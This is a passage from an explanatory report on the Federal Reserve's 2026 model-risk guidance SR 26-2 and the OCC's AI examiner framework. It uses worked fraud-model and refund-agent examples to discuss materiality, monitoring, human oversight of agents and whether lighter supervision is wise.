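| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data |

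The Federal Reserve and the other agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be to count. A logistic regression with seven inputs, like the one in Joseph Breeden's mortgage study, is simple by current standards but presumably still counts. A bank with less than $30 billion in assets can also come within the guidance if it depends heavily on complex models or does business that a traditional community bank would not.

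The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to systems for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, lists other withdrawals, including its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Many money-laundering systems are lists of fixed rules, such as an alert for several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week. The new definition of a model excludes that rule but includes a machine-learned score for the same customer. British supervisors lean toward treating complicated rule-based systems as models.

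How well a system copes with change depends little on whether it learned its rules. Launderers who discover the $10,000 rule can switch to deposits of $7,000, and the rule will miss them just as an outdated model would. Laws against money laundering still apply whichever kind of system a bank uses, so a bank whose rules have stopped working is at legal risk.

### Material models

Under SR 26-2, the effort a bank puts into a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is why the bank uses the model, and the agencies generally consider models riskier if they serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance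 and notice if its use grows.

The agencies want banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including reliance on common data, assumptions and methods. Suppose a bank has 40 lending models, each covering a different 1% of its loans, and all of them use the same estimate of applicants' incomes. No single model looks material, but an error in the income estimate would affect 40% of the loans. The guidance does not address the same risk across banks, such as when ten banks share an income estimate.

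### A fraud model that starts to miss a scam

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets scores a million payments a day with the fraud model from the earlier examples, whose recall falls from 80% to 62.5% when a new scam appears. As in the example of six-monthly checks, the scam starts on 3 March and complete labels take 120 days to arrive.

Before any of this happens, the bank has to decide how material the model is. Every payment passes through the model, so exposure is high and the bank would probably treat it as material, even though fraud prevention is not among the agencies' examples of high-risk purposes. The bank also sets its own performance thresholds, such as a minimum recall of 70%.

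From March to June, the bank should monitor whether the model still works as products, clients and market conditions change. How often depends on the model, the availability of new data and materiality. The 2011 guidance called for early-warning measures when outcomes take a long time to arrive, but SR 26-2 has no equivalent. A bank that looks only at confirmed outcomes would see little cause for concern in these months.

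With monthly checks, the bank sees on 31 July that recall has fallen below 70%. According to SR 26-2, banks then "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. Recalibration would not help much, because the model ranks the scam payments among the safe ones. The bank needs new training data or new inputs, and its validators would normally have to test the rebuilt model before anyone used it. In an urgent case, the bank can use the model before they test it, if it tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring.

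An overlay, such as the rule mentioned earlier that delays large first payments to new payees, would be quicker. A fixed rule like this probably falls outside the definition of a model, so the bank could introduce it without a full validation. The bank would still need to check how many legitimate payments the rule delayed.

By 31 July the model has missed about 26,000 more frauds than it would have at its old recall (175 a day for 150 days). At $1,000 each, they total about $26 million. The 2026 guidance sets no deadline for any of the steps, so the bank decides how much longer to take. The annual review in the 2011 guidance might not have caught the problem sooner, but it limited how long a bank could leave a model unexamined.

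### What an examiner can do about it

The agencies state in SR 26-2 that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, they may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The statement has a precedent in rules from 2021, cited in the same footnote, under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. But it is unusually prominent in SR 26-2, where it appears on the second page.

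If an examiner arrives in December and finds that the bank saw the low recall in July and did nothing, the examiner cannot cite SR 26-2 against the bank and has to argue that the inaction was unsafe or unsound, or that it broke a law. The bank might have trouble defending itself if it ignored its own threshold for five months. There would be less evidence against it if it had never set a threshold, which gives banks a reason not to set one.

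If the bank has $5 billion in capital, a $26 million loss is about 0.5% of it and would not threaten the bank's survival. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors were "prioritizing those matters that lead to a bank's failure" (Bowman, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). By that standard, a failing fraud model would often rank low, however badly it served customers. American customers also usually bear the loss when they authorise a transfer to a criminal, whereas British rules make the sending and receiving banks share the cost of most such refunds. The American bank therefore has less financial reason to fix the model quickly, and SR 26-2 adds little pressure to do so.

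### The exclusion of generative AI and agents

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. A bank should use its existing risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for any tools outside the guidance, including agents.

One fraud system can contain some parts that the new guidance covers and others that are treated separately. The last column of the table refers to the framework the OCC issued in November.

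| Part of the fraud system | SR 26-2 | OCC examiners' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that holds large first payments | Outside the definition | Relevant if an agent acts on the rule |
| Decision trees that score each payment | Covered | Less directly relevant |
| Neural network trained on whole payment histories | Probably covered if it only produces a score | Less directly relevant if it only produces a score |
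| Language model that writes up an alert | Excluded | Relevant |
| Agent that freezes the account | Excluded | Relevant |

SR 26-2 does not define "generative" or "agentic", so the third row is uncertain. The networks in that row learn much as language models do, but they output a fraud score.

The arrangement also divides oversight of failures that involve both models. If the scoring model misses the new scam, those payments never reach the language model. If the language model wrongly clears the few that raise an alert, the scoring model may later be trained on them as genuine payments. A bank that validates the scoring model under SR 26-2 and leaves the language model to its technology department could miss the second problem.

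In April the agencies said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. By the middle of the year, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already made AI part of every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Examiners asked about uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, mainly to find out what banks were doing, and did not prescribe particular practices.

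### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published the framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that adopted "Super Intelligence" as the term for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The term includes ordinary credit models and does not imply that banks use machines more capable than people. The OCC notes that the framework applies more to generative systems and agents, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

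The OCC bases the level of control an AI system needs on the consequences of failure and gives little weight to how sophisticated the system is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 would probably exclude that simple agent both because it follows fixed rules and because it is an agent. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because a bad AI lending decision is still credit risk and a mistaken payment is still operational risk.

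The framework has sixteen components. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), sets out two forms of human control that people often run together:

- Human in the loop: a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect.
- Human on the loop: a person monitors the system while it acts, with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

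Suppose an agent can pay refunds of up to $500, and fraudsters find a story that it always accepts. If false claims arrive at 20 a minute and the person monitoring the agent takes half an hour to notice, the agent may have paid out up to $300,000. Having reviewers approve each payment could stop the first false claim, but only if they can recognise it, and it would delay every honest claim.

The OCC wants the choice to reflect how easily actions can be reversed and their volume, as well as their consequences. A bank can release a wrongly frozen account the same afternoon, though the customer may have missed a rent payment by then. It usually can't recover an instant transfer to a criminal. A bank might therefore let an agent freeze accounts under monitoring but require approval before the agent sends money, or cap the total the agent can send in an hour.

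Performance monitoring should cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average results. In the earlier scam example, the fraud model's overall accuracy falls only from 99.48% to 99.46%, while the number of missed frauds almost doubles. An agent or language model can also change when its supplier updates it, even if customers and criminals behave as before. Morrison Foerster lists reliance on continuously updated models as one reason for a bank to adapt how often it tests a system.

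For more autonomous or consequential uses, a bank may prepare and test plans to detect a failure, suspend the system, continue operating with a fallback process, and repair the damage. These plans can also cover outside agents that reach the bank through its channels, such as a customer's shopping agent.

The framework nearly always uses the verb "may". It sets no expectations for banks, and its requirements apply only to the examiners who use it. It may still influence banks in practice. Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding. A bank that knows what an examiner is likely to ask has a good reason to prepare an answer.

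### The states' guide

State supervisors had acted first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents them, released a guide to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The guide offers questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, and it covers generative AI.

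State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number (Pape, 2026, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), but a much smaller share of bank assets, because most of the largest banks have national charters. Most state-supervised banks are well below $30 billion in assets, so the guide is most useful for the banks to which SR 26-2 is least relevant. It also covers licensed lenders and payment companies that the three federal agencies do not examine as banks, and those firms may depend on fraud and credit models at least as much as banks do.

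### Is lighter guidance better?

Bowman has made the fullest case for the new approach. She argued in the spring that supervisors had gradually applied the 2011 guidance to uses it was never meant for, and that fast-changing technology may need something different. Smaller banks have fewer people to handle the paperwork and still need to innovate. The OCC also presented the April change as a way to reduce unnecessary burden (OCC, 2026). In July, Bowman discussed the Financial Stability Board's draft report on good practice with AI and said that lower-risk uses should get a "lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" (Bowman, 2026, in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*).

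This argument has some merit. British banks told the Bank of England that validators cannot trace how a large language model reaches its output as they can with a logistic regression, and fully validating a tool that tidies up internal memos would waste their time. But these points support sorting AI by use, while SR 26-2 excludes it by technology. The guidance therefore leaves out both the memo tool and an agent that sends payments, although Bowman's emphasis on materiality implies treating them very differently. The OCC's framework largely fixes this problem for the banks it examines. Bowman has also acknowledged that using AI directly in credit decisions about individual customers raises harder legal questions than other uses (Orrick, 2026).

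Critics reply that banks don't know what regulators expect. An article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. This matters because an agent that moves between fraud, customer service and payments can easily end up monitored by three departments with nobody in charge of it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance but insists that banks must still manage the risks.

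Some politicians want more than guidance. State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request was mainly about AI-enabled threats, but the same limits would affect an examiner who wanted a bank to fix its fraud model.

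The agencies can answer that banks don't need a special rule to know they should name a responsible person and test what they deploy. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. The London Whale case also gives the agencies some support. SR 11-7 was already in force, but the OCC still failed to challenge JPMorgan's new VaR model in time, and more detailed guidance would not have helped much if nobody applied it.

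But the same episode can support the critics. An examiner who could cite a firm expectation might have given JPMorgan's model reviewers the influence they lacked, and SR 26-2 gives examiners less to cite.
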